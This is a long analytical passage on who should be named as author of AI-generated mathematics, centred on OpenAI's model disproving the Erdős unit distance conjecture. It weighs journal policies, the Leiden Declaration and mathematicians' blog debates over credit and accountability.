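**The OpenAI paper.** Prose is a smaller problem here, because human editors prepared the manuscript and could add the citations that Wood found missing.

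The main obstacle is the author line. A journal that follows COPE would at least need someone to deal with conflicts of interest and the licence. An ACM journal would need human authors in place of the company. *Authorship in the AI Age* suggests that OpenAI list everyone who worked on the system. It compares OpenAI's paper with the one that verified the Higgs boson, which names only the ATLAS Collaboration on its author line and lists nearly three thousand authors at the end.

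Such a list might satisfy a journal used to large collaborations, but it fits the ACM criteria badly. An engineer who kept the training hardware running may have been essential to the model without contributing to the paper's mathematics or text. As an ACM author, the engineer would also have to take full responsibility for an argument in class field theory. A shorter list of the people who checked and rewrote the proof would fit better. However, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that the people at the end of the process should not be singled out.

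OpenAI gave another reason for not listing people as authors when it announced the ten later results. It said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what the system had done. *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said "we take responsibility for their correctness" and that it had helped prepare the manuscripts.

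Much of what the ACM asks of authors is that they prepare the manuscript and take responsibility for it. They must contribute substantially to some components of the work, but not necessarily to the central idea. OpenAI's staff could therefore sign the paper as authors while stating plainly that the model found the proof. The companion paper already makes this distinction, since nine people signed it but its introduction attributes the main theorem to "an internal model at OpenAI".

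This would meet much of OpenAI's concern about honesty, though perhaps not all of it. Readers usually assume that a mathematics paper's authors proved its theorems, and some would see only the names. If OpenAI refused to list any authors for that reason, the paper would remain ineligible for an ACM journal, however well OpenAI's staff rewrote it.

A physics paper from February 2026 used a different arrangement. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that four theoretical physicists posted it on arXiv with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively. This puts a human name where a journal expects one, but it would not be enough for the ACM, because it does not show what Weil himself contributed or whether he took responsibility for all of the content.

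The OpenAI paper includes the full prompt and a statement on AI use, which cover much of the disclosure the Leiden Declaration calls for. To meet that standard more fully, OpenAI would have to identify the system that wrote the prompt, explain how much of the added text an AI drafted, and declare its financial interest, since it sells access to AI models and the paper is good publicity for them.

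The **companion paper** is the easiest of the three to submit, because nine identifiable people have signed it. They disclose some uses of AI. Besides the footnote about the origin of the proof, they thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for a bound on the class number, and they put quotation marks around a passage from the model's chain of thought. But these remarks are scattered through the text, and the acknowledgements mention only people and funders. A journal that required an AI statement would probably ask for all the disclosures in one place.

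The paper's form could cause more trouble, because a research journal might want only the mathematics. The introduction and proof take up about seven pages, and the nine reflections fill roughly ten more.

Cutting the reflections could reopen the question of who the authors are. Gowers, for example, did not assess the disproof in detail, and his main visible contribution is an essay on what it shows about AI. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what. The paper credits Sawin with the idea of using a single prime but does not divide up the rest of the work on the proof. If the nine sent a shortened version to an ACM journal, they would have to decide which of them had contributed enough to the remaining text and could take responsibility for all of it. Most or all of them might still qualify, but being named on the present paper is not enough to establish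 that.

An editor would also have to consider whether a shorter proof of an already public theorem is novel enough to deserve its own paper. This question would arise even if a human had found the first proof.

Sawin's paper with the explicit exponent has one human author, so it raises no comparable problem. But *Authorship in the AI Age* notes that mathematicians often merge a new result with a paper that quickly improves its bound. It says a merger is not expected here, and the only author line it can suggest for a merged paper is "Sawin and OpenAI". Under COPE's rule, Sawin could be the accountable human if he were willing to answer for OpenAI's part as well as his own. The ACM would still not accept OpenAI as his coauthor.

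### Whether anyone has submitted the papers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no first-hand announcement that the raw output, the OpenAI paper, the companion paper or Sawin's paper had been submitted to a journal or accepted by one.

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nobody has submitted them. Journals normally keep submissions confidential, and mathematicians often wait for acceptance before naming the journal. Refereeing in mathematics can easily take longer than the six and a half months since OpenAI released the proof, so one or more of these papers could be under review.

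## Whether an AI system can be an author

A mathematics paper's author normally both contributes to the mathematics and is accountable for it, which means answering questions about the proof, correcting errors and losing some reputation if the proof is wrong. Mathematicians have rarely needed to separate these two roles, because the person who finds a proof is usually the one best placed to defend it.

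The model supplied the argument for the unit distance proof, as OpenAI announced, but people would have had to respond if a reader had found a gap in it. Whether someone regards the model or people as the author therefore depends on whether they think authorship comes from contributing to a proof or from being accountable for it.

### The argument from accountability

COPE's case against listing AI tools as authors has three premises:

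1. Every author of a paper must be able to answer for it.
2. Answering for a paper means taking responsibility for its content, declaring conflicts of interest, and managing copyright and licences.
3. An AI system can do none of these things.

If all three are true, an AI system cannot be an author.

The claim that AI systems can do none of these things is easiest to defend for copyright and licences, because an AI system is not a legal entity under current law, though a legislature could change that. A commenter under *Authorship in the AI Age*, writing for an ethics consultancy, complained that COPE has "ethics" in its name but relies on law in its statement, and asked academics to decide which of the two they care about.

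Declaring conflicts of interest raises a similar problem. A model could write a sentence disclosing that its maker sells AI, but the interest belongs to the maker, and an editor who discovered a false declaration would have to take it up with the maker.

Responsibility is less straightforward, because it involves more than repairing mistakes. A model might manage that if someone pointed out the mistake and asked for a new proof. A reader commenting under *Quick clarification on authorship* gives a better account: accountability has meaning only if it can make a difference to whoever bears it, and it makes none to software running on a server. A mathematician who publishes a false proof may be embarrassed and may check the next one more carefully. OpenAI could retrain a model after a bad error, but then the company would be responding to the criticism, not the model.

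Publishers already make exceptions to the rule that every author must be able to answer for the paper. The ACM lets a paper list a co-author who died or became incapacitated before publication, if the estate or next of kin agrees. This exception doesn't much support listing the model as an author, because the dead author met the ACM's criteria while alive and the estate can handle legal matters. Still, journals can evidently accept an author who is unable to answer for a paper, as long as somebody else can.

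### An AI as co-author

Another reader under the same post similarly proposes that the ACM change its rules to allow AI co-authors. The reader accepts that an AI cannot be a paper's only author, because of the responsibility requirement. But the ACM already makes each human author responsible for the whole paper, including what their co-authors wrote, so a person would still be responsible for every part of a paper with an AI co-author.

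The author line of the unit distance proof would then list the model and the people at OpenAI who checked and rewrote its argument. Readers would learn more from that than from "OpenAI" alone.

The reader who asked what accountability could change for software also holds that whoever gets the credit for a paper's strengths should take the blame for its flaws. This principle gives authors a reason to be careful, and the reader thinks scholarly publishing has generally accepted it until now. The proposal would violate it, because an AI co-author would share the credit while its human co-authors took all the blame.

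I think this objection is weaker than it looks.

Human co-authors already share credit and blame unevenly. When a combinatorialist and a number theorist write a paper together, each answers for lemmas that only the other fully understands. A model gains nothing from credit, and praise for it benefits the company that sells it, so the principle mainly requires the company to accept the blame. The reader reaches much the same conclusion, and wonders whether AI companies would accept liability for the harm their software does as readily as they take credit for its successes.

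The proposal is therefore workable for papers with at least one accountable human author. Whether journals need it depends on what readers would learn from the model's name that they could not learn from a disclosure statement.

### The argument from honesty

The main argument against putting human names on an AI's proof comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This August 2026 announcement covered results on problems from sphere packing to Ramsey numbers. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the proofs, and people prepared the manuscripts with the same model. The model then formalised each proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

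OpenAI holds that "attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced". Its argument also relies on the claims that an AI system generated the proofs entirely and that readers would take a human name on the author line to mean that a human had found them. If both claims are true, human names would mislead readers about the system's contribution and, OpenAI adds, about the nature of human intellectual work.

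A paper can correct that impression in its text. In their abstract, Alon and colleagues call their companion paper a "human-verified version" of an "OpenAI-generated counterexample". But these nine authors were also presenting a new proof, so OpenAI's staff would have to explain more plainly that their own part was checking and rewriting.

Even if human names would mislead readers, the model is the author only if whatever produces a proof belongs on the author line. OpenAI does not state this premise, and it put the company's name on the unit distance paper, not the model's. Naming the model would itself mislead readers who expect an author to answer for a paper, since they would be wrong to expect that of a model.

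The argument does support disclosure. Kretschmer's proposal to make detailed disclosure compulsory would address most of OpenAI's concern without changing who can be an author. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, goes further, proposing that people get credit only for the parts of a paper that standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Anything the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand.

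Subtracting the model's work from the unit distance paper in this way leaves OpenAI's staff with some credit for choosing the problem and vouching for the answer, but gives nobody credit for finding the proof. Guo's rule does not fit this case exactly, because in May the model was not a standard tool that other mathematicians could use. Guo also recommends that disclosures normally describe what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, instead of advertising a product. Putting a model's brand name on the author line would advertise the product without describing what it did.

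### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) firmly opposes AI authorship. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden. A working group of sixteen people published it on 2 June, two weeks after OpenAI released the proof, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

It lists several values, including that results have "specific authors who take credit for their discovery" and assume responsibility for their correctness. In a recommendation headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship", one of eleven for individual mathematicians, the working group wrote that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems", and that AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result" but does not replace it. Another recommendation makes only the human authors responsible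 for correctness and for citing earlier work fully and accurately.

The declaration's rule on responsibility is easy to apply to the unit distance proof, because people can check the argument and its references. Its rule on credit is harder to apply, because it calls for specific people to take credit for a discovery, and nobody does here. The "collective human labor" presumably includes the engineers who built the model and the mathematicians whose work it learned from, but most of them probably never thought about unit distances. The declaration rules out crediting the model but doesn't make clear who should get the credit instead.

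Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the working group, argues in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026) that signing the declaration is a political decision, meaning that it expresses adherence to certain values. He does not claim that the group's position is provable. "Author" is a social convention, and a fairly recent one according to the philosopher Michel Foucault, so the concept alone does not determine whether an AI can be one.

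Harris supports this with the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics. In 1988 a collaboration at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors on its physics papers, and that its engineers would also be authors on the first one. In 1994 the DØ collaboration at Fermilab required authors to spend twelve hours a week on activities related to its experiments. Both groups needed a rule and chose one, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive the twelve-hour figure from the meaning of "author".

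He also personally thinks that only something that intends to be an author should count as one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the gas leak from a Union Carbide tank at Bhopal. The courts spent decades dividing up the blame, and nobody suggested blaming the tank.

The falling blocks are an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI ran its model on Erdős's problems deliberately. The intention to find proofs belonged to people who have declined to claim authorship, so the proof may have no author by Harris's test. The Bhopal example is a good reason not to hold a machine responsible, but it is little help in deciding whether to give one credit, since the tank had done nothing creditable.

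Harris calls his own analysis beside the point and expects the question to be settled politically. He is probably right that no definition will settle it, but people can still argue about which rule to choose. They can reasonably ask whether a rule leaves someone answerable for each paper and whether it misleads readers.

The mathematicians Gowers and Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, have declined to sign the declaration partly because of this passage. Harris reports that both cited the unit distance counterexample as a result whose legitimate author is an AI. The evidence for Hales's position is Harris's account of a conversation at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia.

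Gowers's own view is more guarded than Harris suggests. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he writes that no human has received credit for the solution and that he thinks none should, but he does not say there that the model should be its author. He agrees with almost all of the declaration's recommendations to individuals and is glad it exists. He did not sign it because it makes confident assertions about several things he is unsure of, including the future of peer-reviewed journals.

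He asks readers to imagine an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and has its solutions formalised automatically, so that nobody seriously doubts them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, much as they accept that stars are not named after astronomers, an idea closer to giving up authorship than to extending it to AI.

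Formalisation would not remove all human responsibility. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check the citations and make sure the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. OpenAI's ten August results came with Lean proofs, but Scientific American reported that many experts grew frustrated with the paper's academic rigour as they read.

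Harris learned of OpenAI's August statement only after finishing his post, and replied that it contradicted the declaration OpenAI professed to respect. He also ran the statement through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-written. Harris has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is, and the result matters little because OpenAI published the sentence as its own position. Another member of the working group made a more useful criticism, telling Harris privately that it was "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI's people to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. OpenAI loses less by this arrangement than an academic would, because it sells the system that gets the credit.

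### Two test cases

In *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow tests his views on two imaginary cases. In one, a researcher writes a paper with a student by email, and they seem to put in equal effort. The researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. In the other, someone builds an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own.

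| Rule for the author line | The student who relays emails | The AI mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Only someone who can answer for the paper | The researcher | A person who vouches for the paper, or nobody |
| An AI may be a co-author if people take responsibility | The researcher and ChatGPT | The AI and a person who vouches for the paper |
| No human name on a proof that an AI generated entirely | The researcher, with a note on ChatGPT's part | No human |
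| Fortnow's own answer | The researcher, though he finds this strange | Whoever built the system |

The student is removed from the author list under every rule. Fortnow finds it strange to call the result a solely authored paper, presumably because the researcher did only half of the work. Stating clearly what ChatGPT contributed would remove much of the strangeness. The researcher would also have to check more, having previously relied on the student to understand half of the argument.

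Like the student, OpenAI's staff passed on mathematics that a model had produced, but they checked it and disclosed where it came from. If the student's fault was passing off unchecked work, the staff could sign the unit distance paper. But if the student should not be listed as an author because they contributed too few ideas, it is harder to justify listing the staff.

Fortnow also thinks that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it. An outside researcher who used it to answer an open question, even with a single prompt, would have to disclose its role but not add the company as a co-author. This rule is practical, but it means that if the same model produced the same proof from the same prompt before and after its release, the company would be an author only the first time. Gowers has already twice seen GPT 5.6 Pro solve, in one attempt, a problem he had thought hard about, with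 his younger collaborators writing the prompts. Fortnow's rule would apparently let the collaborators sign those solutions, but OpenAI's principle would not if the model had generated the whole proof.

For the AI mathematician, Fortnow names the builder as author. But the builder may not have read the paper, and may not know enough mathematics to defend it. Building a system that proves theorems is a different achievement from proving a particular theorem. A builder who signed the paper without checking it would satisfy neither the accountability rule nor OpenAI's principle.

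Fortnow then considers a case where someone merely tells an ordinary AI agent to act as a research mathematician, read papers, prove theorems and write them up, and he leaves open who the author would be. If the agent is a tool, its user would be the author for giving one generic instruction. A commenter under his post similarly proposed that whoever gave the prompt should be the unit distance proof's author. Another replied that an AI had written the prompt, so the author would have to be the person who had prompted that AI. Tracing the instructions back leads to a human, but that person may have contributed nothing to the mathematics.

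### Claude and ChatGPT as credited contributors

Many mathematicians credit AI in an acknowledgement. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures include only the AI use that people chose to disclose.

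The February 2026 physics paper with an OpenAI employee on its author line is a weaker precedent for AI authorship than it first appeared. Its byline names five people and OpenAI, but no AI system. It reads "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI", although Middleton and colleagues reported it as on behalf of ChatGPT.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that certain collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can occur under special conditions, though physicists had often presumed them impossible. It gives explicit formulas for up to six particles, and the six-particle formula has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a much simpler formula for any number of particles in one special case, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the team checked it by hand. Because people and AI systems both contributed, naming human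 authors is not misleading in the way OpenAI later objected to, and the introduction explains what the models did.

That explanation is lost when a citation gives only the names. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites the result as the work of "Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner, Strominger and Weil", without the words "on behalf of OpenAI". Someone who saw only the citation would not know that AI was involved. This is a weakness of relying on disclosure, and the best reason to indicate an AI's role on the author line itself.

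Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, released its own result on unit distances soon after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Fortnow's post joked that "now we have 'Claude' as an author". The joke is weak evidence of how Anthropic signs its papers, but it raises the question of what readers would learn from such a byline.

Anthropic's paper, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, proves a weaker theorem. For infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1 + c log log log n / log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant. Because log log log n grows without limit, this eventually exceeds n^(1+C/log log n) for any fixed C, which refutes the strict form of the conjecture that OpenAI used in its prompt. But the exponent tends to 1, so the result does not refute the looser form, n^(1+o(1)). The construction also uses number fields of growing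 degree, but it gets its unit steps from solutions of u² + v² = 1 in those fields instead of from split primes.

The introduction explains the mathematics but not how Claude found the proof or what people did. Naming Claude as the author would tell readers that an AI produced it, but they would still need a disclosure statement to learn the rest.

It is also unclear what the name "Claude" would refer to. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's team had separate instances of its coding agent, Claude Code, look for approaches using the Claude Mythos model. One instance summarised their ideas and passed them to further instances, which worked independently. Crediting "Claude" would combine all of these into a single author, although each did a different part of the work.

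*The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean version of another proof that the strict form is false, credits the original one-page argument to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to a separate note on provenance, Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Harmonic's Aristotle formalised the argument in one working day. Dividing the credit by task allows the record to name the AI systems without making them authors of the original argument.

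Alpöge also claimed a much bigger result in his own name. On 20 November he posted four pages on his personal website announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that he did so "working with Claude" and that he published a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean the same day.

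## The company as the named author

OpenAI's unit distance paper from May lists only the company as author, without naming the model or any employee. Alpöge, by contrast, put his own name on a proof he had found with Claude. OpenAI's model had no public name, and the company refers to it in the paper only as "our internal model". The paper has no list of contributors or acknowledgments, and it identifies the outsiders who checked the proof only as "external mathematicians".

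When a company is the named author, readers know whom to hold responsible, but not whom to ask about a particular lemma. The paper uses the usual mathematical "we", as in "we disprove the unit distance conjecture". Taken literally, this credits the company with the disproof, whereas the statement on AI use credits the model. Still, a citation to "OpenAI" suggests that an AI was involved, unlike a citation of the gluon paper by its five authors' surnames.

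### Gasarch's names and Bubeck's reply

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, discussed the result there four days after the announcement. In his post, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), he noted that the paper had no human co-authors. He wrote that Lijie Chen had used the internal model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. When a reader asked who had been so audacious as to call the author OpenAI, Gasarch answered that perhaps these three should have been authors.

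Bubeck replied in the comments that Gasarch was wrong and that this was "truly an openai-wide achievement". He added that a lot of work goes into creating a model that can produce such a result, and that it was "simply inappropriate" to single out the "humans at the end of the funnel".

Gasarch immediately conceded the point, citing Bubeck's work on AI at OpenAI. That work is a good reason to believe Bubeck about how much effort went into the model, but a weaker reason to defer to him on whether such effort makes someone the author of a theorem. Mathematicians outside the company can judge that just as well.

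Bubeck's argument also applies only to a short list of authors. If Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should not be the only people named because hundreds of colleagues made their work possible, OpenAI could name the colleagues too. Another reader in the same thread told him that listing the individuals involved would be far more transparent, and Bubeck did not answer there.

In August OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving people off its ten later results, saying that human authorship would misrepresent proofs its system had generated. This is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's reply, which implies that too many people deserve credit for a short list to be fair, because the August statement implies that nobody deserves credit as an author. If no employee is an author because the model found the argument, it is also hard to see why the company should be one. The two reasons are compatible if "OpenAI"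 on the author line means only that the company built the model and answers for the paper. Mathematicians usually mean something different by an author, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### What OpenAI's staff did

The paper describes the staff's work but does not name who did it. People at OpenAI built the model, tested it on Erdős's problems, examined its answer and edited the manuscript.

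Most of the names come from the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. Sellke and Sawhney, who asked Litt to check the proof, are the best documented of the people involved. Gowers learned of the result from Bubeck, and the next morning he and the other eight received an email about it. Bloom gives OpenAI's researchers part of the credit for significantly improving the original proof, but does not name them. The only evidence for Chen's role is Gasarch's post, which gives no source. However, Bubeck objected only to singling out the three people, not to Gasarch's description of what they had done.

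OpenAI has not identified the people who chose the set of problems, set up the system that wrote the prompt, or edited the manuscript. The paper also does not give the number of times the model attempted this problem.

The number of attempts matters because someone who steered a long search has a better claim to authorship than someone who started a single run. Two commenters under Gasarch's post, neither of whom showed any inside knowledge, disagreed about how OpenAI reached the proof. One was certain that the staff had tried many prompts and adjusted the system after each failure. The other replied that the paper prints the exact prompt and that OpenAI's description of a completely automated solution suggests otherwise, but added that the company had surely tried other open problems too.

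Gasarch reports that the writer Gary Marcus calls the proof AI-assisted, not AI-generated. Gasarch finds the question hard and suspects a continuum between the two, but he sides with "AI-generated" because he trusts Alon and colleagues. They write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", but they presumably learned this from OpenAI, since they were outsiders who received the proof after the model had produced it. Their word is therefore much weaker evidence of how many runs came before the proof than of its correctness, for which it is excellent evidence.

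### ATLAS, Bourbaki and Polymath

Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about this paper. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, he compares it to the Higgs boson paper of the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The comparison is good in that the discovery depended on equipment that many people built and operated. Particle physicists accept that those people may sign alongside the few who did the final analysis.

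But the ATLAS paper ends with a full list of authors, so readers can check whether a given physicist was one of them, and the physicist can put the paper on a CV. There is no published list of the people "OpenAI" stands for. Fortnow's comparison therefore supports naming more people rather than none.

A complete list of OpenAI's staff would also differ from the ATLAS list because nobody on it would have thought of the proof. It would include the people who built the model and those who checked its answer. The ATLAS list includes the physicists who worked out what the data showed, along with the people who built the detector.

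Mathematics has its own collective authors, such as Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pseudonym of a mostly French group that has published textbooks since the 1930s. *Historical authorship-paradigm precedents*, an online fact sheet, lists Claude Chevalley, André Weil, Henri Cartan and Jean Dieudonné among the founders. Members elect their successors and, reportedly since 1953, retire at about fifty. The group mainly reorganised known mathematics, so its members lost little credit for new theorems by staying anonymous.

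D.H.J. Polymath is a closer precedent. In 2009 Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. In 2012 the *Annals* published the participants' paper with "D.H.J. Polymath" as its only author. The *Annals*, which Gowers had in mind for the unit distance result, has therefore already accepted an author line that identifies no individual. ACM journals, by contrast, do not allow collective authorship.

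Polymath's participants published under a collective name, but anyone can read their blog comments and see who suggested which idea, including the ideas that failed. OpenAI could similarly publish a statement of what each employee did while keeping the company as the named author.

OpenAI has not always listed the company as the author. Kevin Weil's name is on the gluon paper, and a March 2026 paper on other Erdős problems that OpenAI's models had worked on reportedly lists people as authors. These examples suggest that OpenAI had no general rule against employees signing papers, and that it chose the author line in May specifically for this paper.

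### The charge of marketing

Several anonymous commenters under the two blog posts called the author line deceptive marketing ahead of OpenAI's planned initial public offering. One of them pointed out that papers with very many authors are common and that people cite them without difficulty. On this view, OpenAI left people off the author line to make the model look more independent than it was.

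OpenAI stood to gain from naming no human authors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes AI companies' earlier promises of scientific breakthroughs as corporate marketing, and a famous conjecture disproved with no human named as author looks like such a promise fulfilled. This motive doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to deceive, though. The paper says that people examined, rewrote and edited the model's work, a statement OpenAI could have left out if it had wanted to hide them. Listing well-known mathematicians as authors would also have been good publicity.

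A better reason to want named authors is that mathematicians who sign a paper have their own reputations to protect, separate from the company's, and colleagues can write to them when a press release exaggerates. Discussing the August results, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute earlier ideas correctly in their paper. He blamed the inaccuracies in the announcement on a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

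Naming the company as author may also hurt its staff. In *Unit Distance from Your Own Work*, the anonymous blogger "just a tourist" argues that research careers depend on academic credit and asks what OpenAI's researchers can take with them when they leave. The blogger suspects that companies prefer not to name staff because rivals could then hire them away. This is possible, but the post offers no evidence that OpenAI had this motive, and Gasarch's post named the three researchers within four days, so recruiters could find them anyway. The blogger also counts writing the prompt as uncredited staff work, although an AI wrote it.

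People sometimes willingly leave their names off a paper. In Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), Gasarch imagines two professors who prove a theorem, have their student write it up and then withdraw as authors to help the student's career. It is not publicly known whether Chen, Sellke and Sawhney had a say in how authorship was assigned.

Commercial rivalry may have affected authorship on another project. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on fluid dynamics, alleged that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. This is one party's account, and it is not evidence of why OpenAI signed the unit distance paper as it did. If it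 is accurate, it is a strong argument for authorship rules that companies cannot adjust to suit themselves.

### When an outsider uses the model

Under Fortnow's rule, a released model is a tool, so an outsider could use an OpenAI model that had been released to obtain a proof and publish it without listing OpenAI as a co-author. It is not obvious why a model's release should determine whether OpenAI is listed.

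By Bubeck's reasoning, the result should still be an achievement of the whole company, since the outsider who typed the prompt came at the end of the process even more clearly than Chen did. Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about the May paper but not about this case, so he needs another reason to treat the two cases differently.

The best reason to name OpenAI as the author is probably the work its people did besides generating the proof. In May, they chose the problem, ran the model, had the answer checked and prepared a manuscript. When someone outside the company uses a public model to produce a proof, that person does all of this. OpenAI may not hear of the proof until it appears, and could hardly take responsibility for it.

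This is a good reason to leave the company off, but it depends on who used the model, not on whether the model was public. Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models. If he had used an unreleased one to prove a theorem, a strict reading of Fortnow's rule would make OpenAI his co-author, even though its staff had done no more for him than for any customer. Conversely, if OpenAI's own mathematicians used a public model on a problem they chose and checked the answer carefully, they would have the same claim to authorship as they had in May.

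OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how quickly the rule can change who signs a proof. An internal version found the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The released model may differ from the internal one. If it could find the same proofs, an outsider using it in September would have signed them alone, whereas OpenAI was entitled to sign them in August.

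Scientific instruments offer a more stable distinction. Physicists who design a detector for an experiment often sign the resulting papers because they helped plan the experiment. A microscope's manufacturer, which knows nothing about the experiment, gets at most a mention of the make. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose and not built for this problem or even for mathematics, so most of its engineers are more like the manufacturer than the designers, even before any release. The people who ran the model and checked the unit distance proof differ because they worked on this result. This is close to what Gasarch first proposed.

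The cost of the computing does little to justify naming OpenAI as an author. OpenAI estimated that the computing for its ten August results would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices, which many mathematicians could afford. Axios reports that for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, the company ran roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. Few outsiders could afford that without the company's help, but mathematicians thank their funders without making them authors.

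Unlike a microscope, a model can be improved with data from its customers' use of it. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI denied having looked at Buckmaster's or Alpöge's data. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. If that happened, the customers contributed to the tool, and the company's claim to sole credit for what the tool finds is weaker.

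### Boris Alexeev's suggestion

Some readers suspect that a person at OpenAI supplied the main idea. They point to Tsimerman's remark in the companion paper that he followed Boris Alexeev's suggestion to look for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. Some of them say that Alexeev works for OpenAI and was probably involved in producing the proof.

Neither the OpenAI paper nor the companion paper lists Alexeev's employer or describes any role for him in finding the proof, so neither confirms the connection. He also had a separate reason to think about the problem, since he had co-written a paper on unit distances in small sets of points that did not involve AI.

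Even if he did work there, his suggestion differs from the idea that made the proof succeed. He proposed fields of bounded degree, but the model's construction requires degrees that grow without limit. Alon and colleagues call growing degree "a novel ingredient" of the argument.

There is also no evidence that the suggestion reached the model. The prompt does not mention number fields or a preference for a counterexample. A hint could have reached the model less visibly, for example if someone had stopped unpromising runs and restarted them, but nobody has shown that this happened. The model did not need a hint from Alexeev to consider number fields, since Alon and colleagues note that the idea of using them against the conjecture was "not altogether new".

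Evidence of such a hint would matter a good deal for authorship, because whoever gave it would have contributed a mathematical idea, which is more than checking an answer. OpenAI could then no longer describe the solution as completely automated.

### Erdős's $500

Bloom concludes that "the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem", but he does not discuss who should get the money. Erdős died in 1996, and his friend Ronald Graham looked after the prizes until his own death in 2020. A claimant would depend on whoever now honours the offers.

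OpenAI has the simplest claim to the prize because it is the paper's only named author and, unlike the model, can own money. Chen, Sellke and Sawhney could argue that the prize was meant for people, but according to OpenAI they did not find the disproof. The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper proved the theorem only after reading the model's argument.

OpenAI may not want Erdős's $500 prize, since Axios reports that the company does not intend to claim the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for the Navier–Stokes problem. There appears to be no public report that anyone has claimed or received the $500.

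## Credit for the mathematicians who checked and improved the proof

The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper have little claim to Erdős's $500, but they did work that mathematicians normally reward. They checked, explained and simplified the model's argument, and one of them, Will Sawin, extended it in a paper of his own.

Someone who checks a proof usually gets a line of thanks, or no named credit if they did it as an anonymous referee. Someone who explains a proof can publish the explanation under their own name, but credit for the theorem still goes to whoever proved it. Someone who extends a theorem normally publishes the extension as a separate paper. If authors hear of a simpler proof before they publish, they may thank the person who found it or invite that person to be a coauthor. After publication, the person can write up the simpler proof alone.

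In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Noga Alon recalls that several people found simpler proofs of the 1984 upper bound for the unit distance problem, and calls László Székely's the shortest and most elegant. Székely published it under his own name, but mathematicians still credit the bound to Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter. By that precedent, the nine can publish a simpler disproof of the conjecture under their own names without taking the credit for disproving it.

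### How the checking went

Daniel Litt checked the proof for OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, then spent much of the following weekend on possible optimisations and variants. He thinks his colleagues' ideas have since superseded these. Sawin said in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* that the company's email reached him on a Friday night or Saturday morning, that he thought about it all weekend, and that by Monday he had decided to write a paper.

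This was probably the weekend of 9 and 10 May, because the companion paper's bibliography gives Saturday 9 May as the access date for Thomas Bloom's web page on the problem. If so, the nine mathematicians had about eleven days before OpenAI's announcement to check the proof, find a simpler one and write their reflections.

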